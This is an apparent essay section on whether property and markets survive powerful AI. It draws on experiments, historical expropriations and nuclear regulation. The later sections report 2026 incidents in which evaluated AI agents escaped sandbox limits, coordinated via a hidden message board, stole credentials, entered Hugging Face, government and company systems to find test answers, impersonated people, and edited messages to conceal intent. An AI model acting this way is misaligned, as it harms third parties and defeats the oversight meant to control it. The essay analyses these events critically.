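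The experimenters were an authority that no participant could overpower. They banned threats, and anyone who made one would be sent out without their earnings. "No court" meant only that nobody protected the red and blue items. The experimenters still paid everyone what they had earned, so participants relied completely on a third party to honour what the items were worth.

Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, reached a more encouraging result in a different game. Participants could give resources away, try to take them, or resist at a loss to both sides. Many began by taking, but over time they shifted to giving voluntarily and receiving in return, though the instructions had not suggested this. Their supplies rose and fell at different times, so a gift in a good period worked as insurance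 for a bad one. Such insurance gives near equals a good reason to cooperate, but it gives none to an AI system that never expects to need help from people.

Experimenters can make participants less equal. *Competition or Collusion* describes a design in which "elites" help "peasants" to produce and can also take their earnings. The design varies peasants' access to different elites to study the effect on expropriation and violence. It resembles Thompson's flight game, in which people limit theft by moving to a rival. But an elite who depends on peasants for income still has an encompassing interest in their output, and the experimenter can stop the game.

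### Test markets for AI agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment in which some agents built on language models represent consumers and others represent businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, which lets researchers measure how much they benefit from the agents' trading. The researchers also use the environment to study how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

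These are sensible things to test before people let AI agents shop for them. An agent that falls for a misleading offer could cost its owner money even if every contract is valid. This is a smaller version of the earlier example, where a baker loses the bakery through a loan no human could understand.

But an agent that can only search, talk and make deals can't show whether it would respect property. In this respect the marketplace resembles the early version of the red and blue game, in which the software made theft impossible. Kimbrough and colleagues learned about property by changing only that feature, so that theft became possible. A comparable test would let AI agents take goods without paying and give some of them much more power than the others. The experiments in *AI Agent Economics*, in which agents began exchanging resources without economic instructions, likewise provide more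 evidence about whether AI agents can trade than about whether they would keep trading if they could steal.

Even a test market that allowed theft would have a serious limit, because the experimenter could end the run at any time. An agent might behave well because it valued trade, because its training discouraged theft, or because it expected a person to notice theft and shut it down. These motives would produce the same sales records and would lead to different behaviour only if nobody could intervene. Researchers can't safely create that condition with a powerful system. They can try to convince an agent that nobody is watching, but a capable agent may suspect a test. Real breaches, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, at least show how agents act towards outsiders who never agreed to take part.

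### A simulated struggle over British capitalism

In *Will AI kill capitalism?* (2026), the British journalist Paul Mason describes a wargame he built about how the gains from AI might be divided in the United Kingdom. Its five factions are the state, established companies such as supermarkets and banks, workers, the American AI giants, and China. Over six electoral cycles up to 2060, they can try to coexist or make drastic moves, such as a mass strike against AI or a ban on corporate ownership of it. The factions remember what others did to them and which tactics failed.

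Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times with randomly varied inputs, as a Monte Carlo simulation. He reports that none of the starting values he tried produced a stable capitalism by 2060. When the state stayed democratic, it nearly always sided with domestic companies and workers against the American firms, even though this meant second-rate AI and lower productivity. In many runs, Britain became "post-capitalist".

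The result is less certain than the number of runs suggests. Varying the starting values tests whether the result depends on them, but every run uses the same rules. Under one rule, the state must ally with either the established companies or the American giants if support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40 per cent. Mason argues that falling wages would leave corporation tax as the only source of revenue. A real government could also tax land, spending or capital, as Trammell and Patel propose, and might then not need to ally with either group.

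The list of available moves matters just as much. Suppose that in each of six rounds there is a 30 per cent chance that some faction permanently ends stable capitalism. Capitalism then survives all six rounds about 12 per cent of the time, or less than 2 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent a round. These chances are invented, but they show how a game with several hostile factions and drastic moves can make collapse nearly certain before anyone runs it. Kimbrough's program had the opposite problem, since it left out the rule that allowed people to cooperate. A simulation of British politics could easily leave out a compromise that real politicians would find.

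Mason writes that the post-capitalist outcome did not surprise him, because he had predicted in 2015 that information technology could gradually replace market forms of reward. His expectations are a reason to have someone with different ones write a rival set of rules, though they don't make the simulation wrong. The simulation is less useful as a forecast than as an account of how political conflict, which many economic models leave out, might follow a collapse in wages.

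His simulation also concerns a danger other than the loss of human control. People run all five factions, and AI is something they own, ban or fight over. If British voters replaced capitalism with shared ownership of AI, people would still decide how the economy worked, and a later government could reverse the change.

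## Historical evidence on courts, expropriation and dangerous technologies

Historical cases provide evidence on how markets cope when one of their conditions fails and on what stronger parties do when nobody can stop them, but none directly tests an irreversible loss of control to AI. Many people who lost courts, land or political power had some chance of getting them back, and all of them lost to other people. British voters in Mason's wargame can also reverse a decision later.

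### Lending to a king

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and returned the principal only in 1628. North and Weingast (1989) use episodes like this in *Constitutions and Commitment* to explain why lenders distrusted English kings.

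The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and strengthened Parliament. Afterwards, the Crown could propose spending but only Parliament could authorise it, and judges gained political independence. North and Weingast use government borrowing to test the effect of these limits, because lenders lose money if they misjudge a ruler. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. A borrower who suddenly wants far more money normally has to pay a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as much safer.

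A high interest rate can reflect a lender's distrust. For example, a lender who could safely earn 4 per cent in Holland would earn about the same, on average, from a one-year English loan at 14 per cent with a 9 per cent chance of losing everything.

The Bank of England, founded in 1694, gave the government a stronger reason not to cheat its lenders. The Bank managed the government's loans and would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying it, so a government that defaulted would have cut off its own credit.

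Several economic historians reject this account. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, Gregory Clark (1996) found no significant change in returns on private capital after 1688 and concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well.

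Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, adds evidence from the accounts of the Corporation of London, the city's government. Interest rates in London fell by 3.5 percentage points during the seventeenth century, before the revolution, and briefly reached 4 per cent around 1680.

The critics seem right that 1688 did not suddenly make property safe. But Sussman also finds that the Corporation borrowed more cheaply than the king because lenders trusted it more, which fits North and Weingast's general idea. The Corporation's good credit did not protect it from the king, however. It defaulted in 1683 after the cost of rebuilding London strained its finances, and the king suspended its privileges a few months later.

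Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of 1688 on different grounds. He thinks people had doubted the Stuart kings' respect for Parliament's rights more than their respect for private property. Parliament had granted James II most of his income for life, but it granted William customs revenue for six months, then another six months, then a year.

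Cox estimates that Parliament could cut off about £2.2 million of William and Mary's annual income of about £2.9 million. If it could do so within a year, and the Crown discounted future income at 10 per cent, the threat was worth 69 per cent of the Crown's annual income. The figure for James II was 7 per cent. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700. War with France probably explains part of the increase, but Parliament was more willing to pay for a war when it could cut off the funds.

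This mechanism depended on the king needing Parliament's money, and an AI system that ran its own mines and power stations would not need such grants.

The English case also suggests that lenders are slow to reward better institutions. *Institutions, Deficits, and Wars* extends Sussman and Yafeh's work to other countries and periods, and finds that wars and instability consistently affect borrowing costs, while reforms usually have no effect in the short run. It is also unclear whether secure property caused England's later growth. *Institutions, Property Rights, and Economic Development in Historical Perspective* (Angeles 2011) reviews the research on the Industrial Revolution and finds that it does not support this explanation.

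### Protection from rulers and protection from cheats

Courts can help a baker collect from a customer who doesn't pay, while limits on rulers can keep the government from taking the bakery. England strengthened its courts and restrained its rulers at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from its history which protection mattered more. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, tried to separate the effects of the two by comparing former European colonies.

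Acemoglu and Johnson's "Unbundling Institutions" measures protection against the powerful mainly by a seven-point score for the limits on a country's executive. Its main measure of contract enforcement is an index of "legal formalism", which counts the formal steps needed to collect on a bounced cheque. According to World Bank figures cited in the paper, collecting a simple commercial debt took about 495 days in the Dominican Republic and 50 in New Zealand.

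A plain comparison of rich and poor countries would prove little, because wealth may also pay for better courts. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used instrumental variables, which are outside influences that changed a country's institutions but, by assumption, affected its present income in no other way. They used one instrument for each type of protection:

- **Settler mortality.** Where disease killed many European settlers, colonisers tended to set up governments that extracted wealth from the local population. Where settlers survived, they demanded limits on government. These differences tended to last after independence.
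- **Legal origin.** Britain imposed common law on its colonies, while most other colonisers imposed civil law, which requires more formal steps to collect a debt.

Of the two measures, settler mortality predicted only limits on the executive, and legal origin predicted only legal formalism. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-point increase in each measure, with standard errors in brackets.

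| Outcome in the 1990s | One more point of limits on the executive | One more point of legal formalism |
|---|---|---|
| Log of income per person | 0.99 (0.29) | 0.05 (0.24) |
| Investment, percentage points of GDP | 4.70 (1.87) | −0.80 (1.55) |
| Private credit, as a fraction of GDP | 0.27 (0.10) | −0.08 (0.08) |
| Stock market value, as a fraction of GDP | 0.20 (0.09) | −0.16 (0.07) |

An increase of 0.99 in the log of income means income is about 2.7 times as high. The standard error is 0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from about 1.5 to 4.8 times. Slow debt collection had no clear effect on income, investment or credit, but it was associated with smaller stock markets.

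Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that people can work around a bad court. A bank, for example, can charge more interest, ask for collateral or lend only to customers it knows. But nobody can write a contract that stops the government from taking a bakery, because the government decides which contracts are enforced. Acemoglu and Johnson call this a conjecture and limit it to legal systems that are not "extremely dysfunctional", so their results provide little evidence about an economy with no courts.

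The settler-mortality figures have attracted the most criticism. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, found that 36 of the 64 countries in the study that introduced the figures had mortality rates borrowed from other countries, and that the data combined death rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign. After he corrected for these problems, the estimates became unreliable. Defenders of the data object that one of his corrections discards almost 60 per cent of the sample. The dispute continued in 2024, when the blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper* included a colleague's complaint that the data could support almost any theory.

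Acemoglu and Johnson's result does not depend entirely on the settler mortality figures. When they used population density in 1500 instead, the estimate for income was 0.88 rather than 0.99. Density also has a weakness, because places that were crowded in 1500 may differ today for reasons other than their governments.

The finding that contract enforcement hardly matters is also open to doubt. Boehm and Oberfield (2018), in *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs*, compared Indian states and found that weak enforcement reduces productivity enough to matter for the whole economy. The harm is greatest when a supplier has to make something for one particular buyer. An oven built to fit one bakery is hard to sell elsewhere, so its maker wants a court that will make the baker pay. Braunfels (2016), in *Further Unbundling Institutions*, though, again found no benefit from contract enforcement among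 former colonies. He did find a strong effect from limits on political elites and some evidence of an effect from property rights.

Other evidence comes from comparing neighbouring areas rather than from expert scores of whole countries. An opinion piece in Fair Observer cites Melissa Dell's study of the *mita*, a forced-labour system in the Andes that ran from 1573 to 1812. Dell compared households on either side of the system's old boundary and found that consumption today is about 25 per cent lower on the side that was subject to forced labour. The same article mentions a study of African peoples divided by colonial borders, in which better national institutions did not reliably bring more local development.

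These studies suggest that protection from the strongest party is the hardest of the four conditions to replace. People have found partial substitutes for courts, but rarely for a ruler's restraint. The *mita* lasted more than two centuries, so a stronger party can keep production going that long without letting workers refuse.

### Trade without a state

People have sometimes traded over long distances without relying on a state. The best-known example comes from Avner Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), which draws on letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue. In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business around the Mediterranean through agents in distant ports. An agent in Sicily could easily have sold a merchant's goods and lied about the price.

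Greif argues that the merchants prevented their agents from stealing by sharing news and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group. Suppose an agent earns 10 a year from each merchant he serves, could steal 50 from one of them, and has a discount factor of 0.8. If only the victim would drop him, he would lose future commissions worth 40, so stealing pays. If he serves five merchants and all five would drop him, he would lose 200, so he stays honest.

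Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie read the surviving letters differently. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), they argue that the merchants often used courts and that the letters contain little evidence of collective punishment. Greif disputes this. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, conclude more generally that private arrangements have not historically replaced public institutions in making markets work.

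Even on Greif's account, the arrangement worked for a group small enough to exchange news by letter, and agents who cheated risked losing work they needed. It would give an AI system a reason to be honest only if the system needed future business from the people it might cheat.

Somalia is a larger example. Its central government collapsed in 1991. *Better Off Stateless* (2007), by the economist Peter Leeson, found that 14 of 18 measures of development were better in 2000–2005 than in the government's last years. Infant mortality fell from 152 to about 115 per 1,000 births, and telephones became much more common, but adult literacy and school enrolment fell.

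Clans did much of what courts do elsewhere. Under customary law, a person's relatives shared responsibility for compensating anyone he wronged, so they had a reason to control him. In the livestock trade, brokers vouched that animals were not stolen. These arrangements supported domestic trade and exports in a country of several million people, though mostly in businesses that did not need large, long-term loans.

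The comparison favors statelessness more than it may appear to. The previous government had been unusually predatory, and comparing the late 1980s with the early 2000s leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s. Somalis abroad also sent money home, and mobile phones spread across Africa in countries with and without governments. Leeson's evidence therefore supports the claim that having no state can be better than having a very bad one, but it doesn't show that trade is safe from a party more powerful than any clan.

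Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) examines trade between much less equal parties. In nineteenth-century west central Africa, armed caravans from the coast could overpower many of the interior villages that produced ivory, rubber and wax. The villagers kept little on hand to steal and took payment in advance. Once a caravan had paid, it needed the villagers alive and free to work so that it could collect what they owed. Thompson's credit game is based on this history.

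Encouragingly, trade survived such a difference in strength. But only the villagers could supply the goods the caravans wanted, and the caravans could not easily move in and collect those goods themselves. When buyers wanted people instead, trade in the same region was catastrophic, and slave ships carried more than five million captives away from west central Africa during the Atlantic slave trade. Debt gave a caravan a reason to protect the villagers only while their work was worth more to it than the price they would bring as captives.

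### Treaties with a stronger party

Native Americans lost nearly all their land despite having property customs, treaties and, later, access to American courts. Justin Farrell and colleagues measured the loss in *Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* (2021) by comparing historical records of where peoples lived in what is now the United States with maps of the land tribes hold today.

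Tribes lost an estimated 98.9 per cent of their land if shared territory is counted once for each tribe, and 93.9 per cent if it is counted only once. About 42 per cent of the tribes in the historical records have no recognised land today. The others hold an average of 2.6 per cent of their former area. The remaining land tends to be hotter and is less likely to contain oil or gas. The historical boundaries are approximate and the records leave out some peoples, but no plausible error would change the finding that tribes lost most of their land.

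The United States ratified more than 370 treaties with Native nations, many of which transferred land in return for payment. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney explain the choice between treaties and war by the cost of fighting. Settlers who had to do their own fighting often preferred to negotiate. Once the United States had a large standing army, settlers could gain land while taxpayers paid for the fighting and soldiers did it, and battles became more common.

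The newcomers' aims also mattered. Fur traders needed Native hunters and so had a reason to keep trading with them, but farmers wanted the land itself, as the AI does in the earlier extension of Thompson's monopoly game.

American courts sometimes helped Native nations but did not reliably protect them. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. With a single lawful buyer, they had little power to demand a fair price. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Six years later, federal troops drove the Cherokee west anyway, and thousands of them died. In 1903, the Court accepted that Congress could break a treaty with a Native nation without that nation's consent.

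Private ownership did not stop Native Americans from losing land. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided much tribal land into individual plots and opened much of the rest to outsiders. Many owners then lost their plots through sales or unpaid taxes. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The legal system kept operating during these losses, as it had when English villagers lost their commons.

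Courts can still partly correct some expropriations. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. After an irreversible loss of control to AI, no court could make such an award.

The seizure of Native American land is good evidence that written rights offer little protection when the stronger party wants the land, controls the final court and no longer needs the owners. It is poor evidence about what an AI would want. Native Americans faced other people, some of whom opposed the seizures on moral grounds, while an AI system might care about human rights more than nineteenth-century settlers did, or not at all.

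### Owners who kept their wealth after losing power

White South Africans gave up their monopoly on political power in 1994. According to a government audit published in 2017, they still owned 72 per cent of individually owned farmland, although they made up less than a tenth of the population. Earlier white governments had taken much of that land from Black South Africans. The majority that now controlled the state had a strong moral claim to the land but left most of it with its owners.

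The owners kept several protections. They had negotiated a constitution with a property clause, they could vote and go to court, and the new government needed their crops, taxes and skills. It also wanted foreign investment, which seizures might have deterred. Their case is the best historical support for the hope that people could stay rich after AI systems had taken over most decisions.

Zimbabwe shows how quickly such protection can fail. White farmers kept much of their land for two decades after majority rule began in 1980. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's 4,000 or so white-owned farms, even though they produced valuable exports. It ignored court rulings against the seizures, and in 2005 it changed the constitution to stop owners from challenging the seizures in court. Farm output fell sharply.

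When Zimbabwe's government began seizing commercial farms in 2000, it had just lost a referendum and faced a serious election challenge, so it had reason to value staying in power above future harvests. In Mancur Olson's terms, it was changing from a stationary bandit, who protects production in order to keep taxing it, into a roving one, who takes what he can now. In 2020 the government agreed to pay the farmers $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, though it was short of money to pay them.

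Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021) that slaveholding families in the American South lost much of their wealth when slavery ended, but that by 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of families who had been equally rich but owned fewer slaves. Marriages and connections with other elite families seem to have helped them recover.

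Such connections are valuable when other people own businesses and hand out jobs, but they would be worth much less if AI systems did both. In all these cases, owners who lost power but kept or regained wealth still had something that the people around them wanted.

### Keeping the bomb out of the market

A large nuclear war could destroy the courts, customers and property on which markets depend. Yet capitalist economies have coexisted with nuclear weapons since 1945 and have grown much richer. This seems to contradict the claim that a market economy is incompatible with a technology that could end it.

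The United States put nuclear technology under government control rather than leaving it to the market. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a government body that owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can power a bomb) and, with narrow exceptions, the plants that produced it. The act also banned patents on weapons and restricted the sharing of nuclear information. Companies could run government plants under contract, but they could not build bombs to sell.

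Congress loosened the government's monopoly in 1954, when it let companies own power reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own nuclear fuel. The law therefore let companies use nuclear technology to produce electricity, which had an ordinary market, but left weapons, which no private owner could safely have, with the government.

The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war until 2026 would have been about 46 per cent. Even with an annual risk of 3.8 per cent, the chance would have been about 5 per cent. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war therefore rule out a very high constant risk, but not one that would probably lead to war within a few centuries.

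Government ownership did not prevent a race either. The US government's monopoly stopped private companies from competing over the bomb, but it could not stop other governments, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation has probably done more than any law to keep them from using the weapons on one another. The threat works because each government has cities it doesn't want to lose, whereas an AI system that can copy itself elsewhere is harder to threaten.

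### Who pays for a reactor accident

Even civilian reactors needed special treatment. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per reactor. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Electricity companies did not want to risk bankruptcy, and suppliers feared lawsuits.

Congress answered with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The government promised to pay up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, and the law capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, or 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case. This made the owner of a reactor judgment-proof by law as well as in practice. If an accident had cost more than the cap, victims or taxpayers would have borne the rest.

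One objection to the Price-Anderson cap on nuclear liability is that it subsidises a dangerous technology. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year under the rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method in a published comment and reduced the estimate to about $2.3 million. Both estimates depend on guesses about very rare accidents.

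Congress later moved much of the cost back to the industry. If the damages from an accident exceed the reactor's own insurance, every other reactor owner has to contribute, which makes roughly $16 billion available. This gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other reactors, unlike the AI companies in the earlier examples, which would lose everything in a disaster whoever caused it. But the pool works only if the other companies, the courts and the currency survive the accident.

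Removing the liability cap would not make owners able to pay. Japanese law does not limit a reactor operator's liability, but after the 2011 Fukushima accident the operator could not cover the damage on its own, and the government took control of the company to keep it going. Safety therefore has to depend heavily on licences and inspections. A later section examines insurers' current caution about AI, which raises a similar difficulty.

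Market economies have existed for decades alongside nuclear technology that could destroy them. This refutes the strongest version of the argument, that the mere possibility of destruction makes the two incompatible. But it gives little support for leaving such a technology to competition. The United States kept the weapons in government hands, licensed the reactors and wrote special rules for damage that reactor owners could not pay for. I think a market economy could coexist with nuclear technology because profit didn't determine who could build the weapons.

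The same approach may not work for AI. Bomb material is hard to make and leaves physical traces, while anyone with a copy of an AI model's files and suitable computers can run it. AI's useful and dangerous capabilities are also harder to separate, since the same system might design medicines and break into computers. A warhead stays where its owner puts it, but a superintelligence might not, so transferring legal ownership of one from a company to a government would not by itself give the government control.

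Government ownership of AI would also revive Weingast's dilemma in a more severe form than nuclear weapons did, because AI, unlike a bomb, could replace a government's workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

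## What AI agents have done to other people's property, and how the law responded

A company can own an AI agent without controlling what it does. In 2026, agents entered computers belonging to a software platform, several other organisations and the Australian government. Neither those owners nor the people running the agents had agreed to this. The incidents are evidence about whether today's agents respect ownership and whether people can still correct them when they don't. They provide little evidence about a party too strong to punish, because these agents were not superintelligences.

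### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around these limits, left messages for one another, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, seemed a likely place to find the answers.

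From 11 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials, which work like passwords and keys, and some private data. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California's later lawsuit alleges about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

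Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported the intrusion when the company did not know whose agents were behind it. By then the company had rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. The commercial AI services it first tried refused to analyse the attack records, because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a freely available model on its own computers instead.

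OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI admitted this publicly on 21 July. In the meantime, the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

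OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

Hugging Face could secure its systems again, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But although a court can order a thief to return an oven, it cannot make copied information secret again. It can at most award compensation for the lost secrecy and prohibit further use of the information.

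### Three organisations that had no idea

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that the tests, which were hacking exercises, were entirely simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

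This makes the first steps easier to excuse as a mistake, like a locksmith going to the wrong house for a practice break-in. How each model acted when it saw signs that the target was real is more telling.

Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

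Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three accidents are not a controlled comparison. The warning is well founded because the models faced different targets and clues.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it blamed the way the tests were run more than the models' aims. It offered to help the victims fix their systems but did not name them, so outsiders can't easily check whether anyone received compensation.

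### A maintainer who refused

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour.

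AISI found no harm from the agents' actions, so there was little to compensate. It helped the platform that hosted the project to remove what the agents had left behind, and it contacted the people they had approached. Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the other cases because Anthropic and OpenAI built the models, but AISI, a government body, ran them with open internet access and with the developers' filters off. AISI accepted that it had not reconsidered those choices quickly enough as the models improved. It also wrote that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that alert people had stopped them when no technical barrier would have.

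### Twelve weeks to an email

On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public statistics. OpenAI said the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company learned of the access in August and emailed the government on 10 September at a publicly listed address.

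Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The agents had also accessed data in at least four other federal and state government websites.

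Unlike a private victim, Australia can change the law. It set up a task force, began to examine whether the breach was illegal, and is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The pressure seems to have had some effect. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

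| Owner of the systems | First known intrusion | Who noticed first | When the owner knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July |
| Three organisations entered by Claude models | April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic reached |
| Australian government (Medicare) | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September |

We know how four of the owners in this table learned of an intrusion. Only Hugging Face found the intruder without help, while the other three relied on a developer to search its records and disclose what it found. This reliance gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a company pays a $1 million fine if it reports a breach, and a victim has a one-in-four chance of discovering an unreported one. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the fine for a concealed breach is above $4 million. A reporting law therefore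 needs to punish concealment much more heavily than the breach itself.

### What the counts can and cannot show

Nobody knows how often agents break into other people's systems. Anthropic found six such runs, about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, while AISI found ten, about one in 12. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models. AISI deliberately left the internet open, set a hard task, and sometimes misconfigured it so that the agent believed it had no permitted solution. Its ten runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left.

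The totals for OpenAI measure different things. The company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of instances, including some in which agents only tried to avoid monitoring.

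Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Two outside firms, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May.

The agents in the best-documented cases were also doing what their task rewarded. Their developers had told them to break into something, often with safeguards reduced, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its agents' actions. An ordinary agent, such as one that buys flour for a bakery, has no such instruction, so these cases are poor evidence of how often it would steal. They are better evidence that an agent under pressure to finish a task may use other people's property to do so, which the earlier market experiments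 with AI agents could not show.

### Whether the agents recognised property

Some agents understood that a system belonged to someone else. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote in its recorded reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Another paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face's real systems, but a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

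The agents were sometimes more considerate towards one another. When one asked the rest to wait while it prepared to copy a dataset, they did, although others complained that such requests were ignored. The agents had the beginnings of a rule for taking turns, but it did not protect the company they were robbing.

None of the agents seems to have wanted wealth. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic likewise found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. The agents more closely resemble Pinter's, which divert effort from useful work to raise a score, than Thompson's superintelligence, which seeks zinc. But the Hugging Face attack did not raise the score. Most of the agents already had the correct answer and wrongly believed that the test would also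 check how they had found it.

In Thompson's sanctions game, the AI buys instead of stealing because it expects punishment. These agents had no assets to lose, and there is no sign that the prospect of a lawsuit affected them. The developer pays any fine and can then retrain the agent, confine it or switch it off. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated the research model that took part in the attack and restricted its researchers' access to the model. For now, the law restrains agents only through the people who own them, so it works only while those people can still control them.

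### What the developers stopped

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble. AISI cut its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

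The companies gave something up by making these decisions, which is evidence against the simplest version of the race described earlier, in which a company with a rival never waits. But they made them after agents had already entered other people's systems, and OpenAI decided for itself what was safe enough to release. The decisions are therefore weak evidence that a company would hold back because of a danger that had not yet led to an embarrassing incident.

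### Lawsuits over what an agent did

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws. The fraud law applies to people who "knowingly" enter a computer without permission, and it is unclear whether the developer's knowledge or the agents' counts. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, but some of its agents apparently recognised what they were doing. The non-profit argues that a developer can't escape responsibility by saying an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the case.

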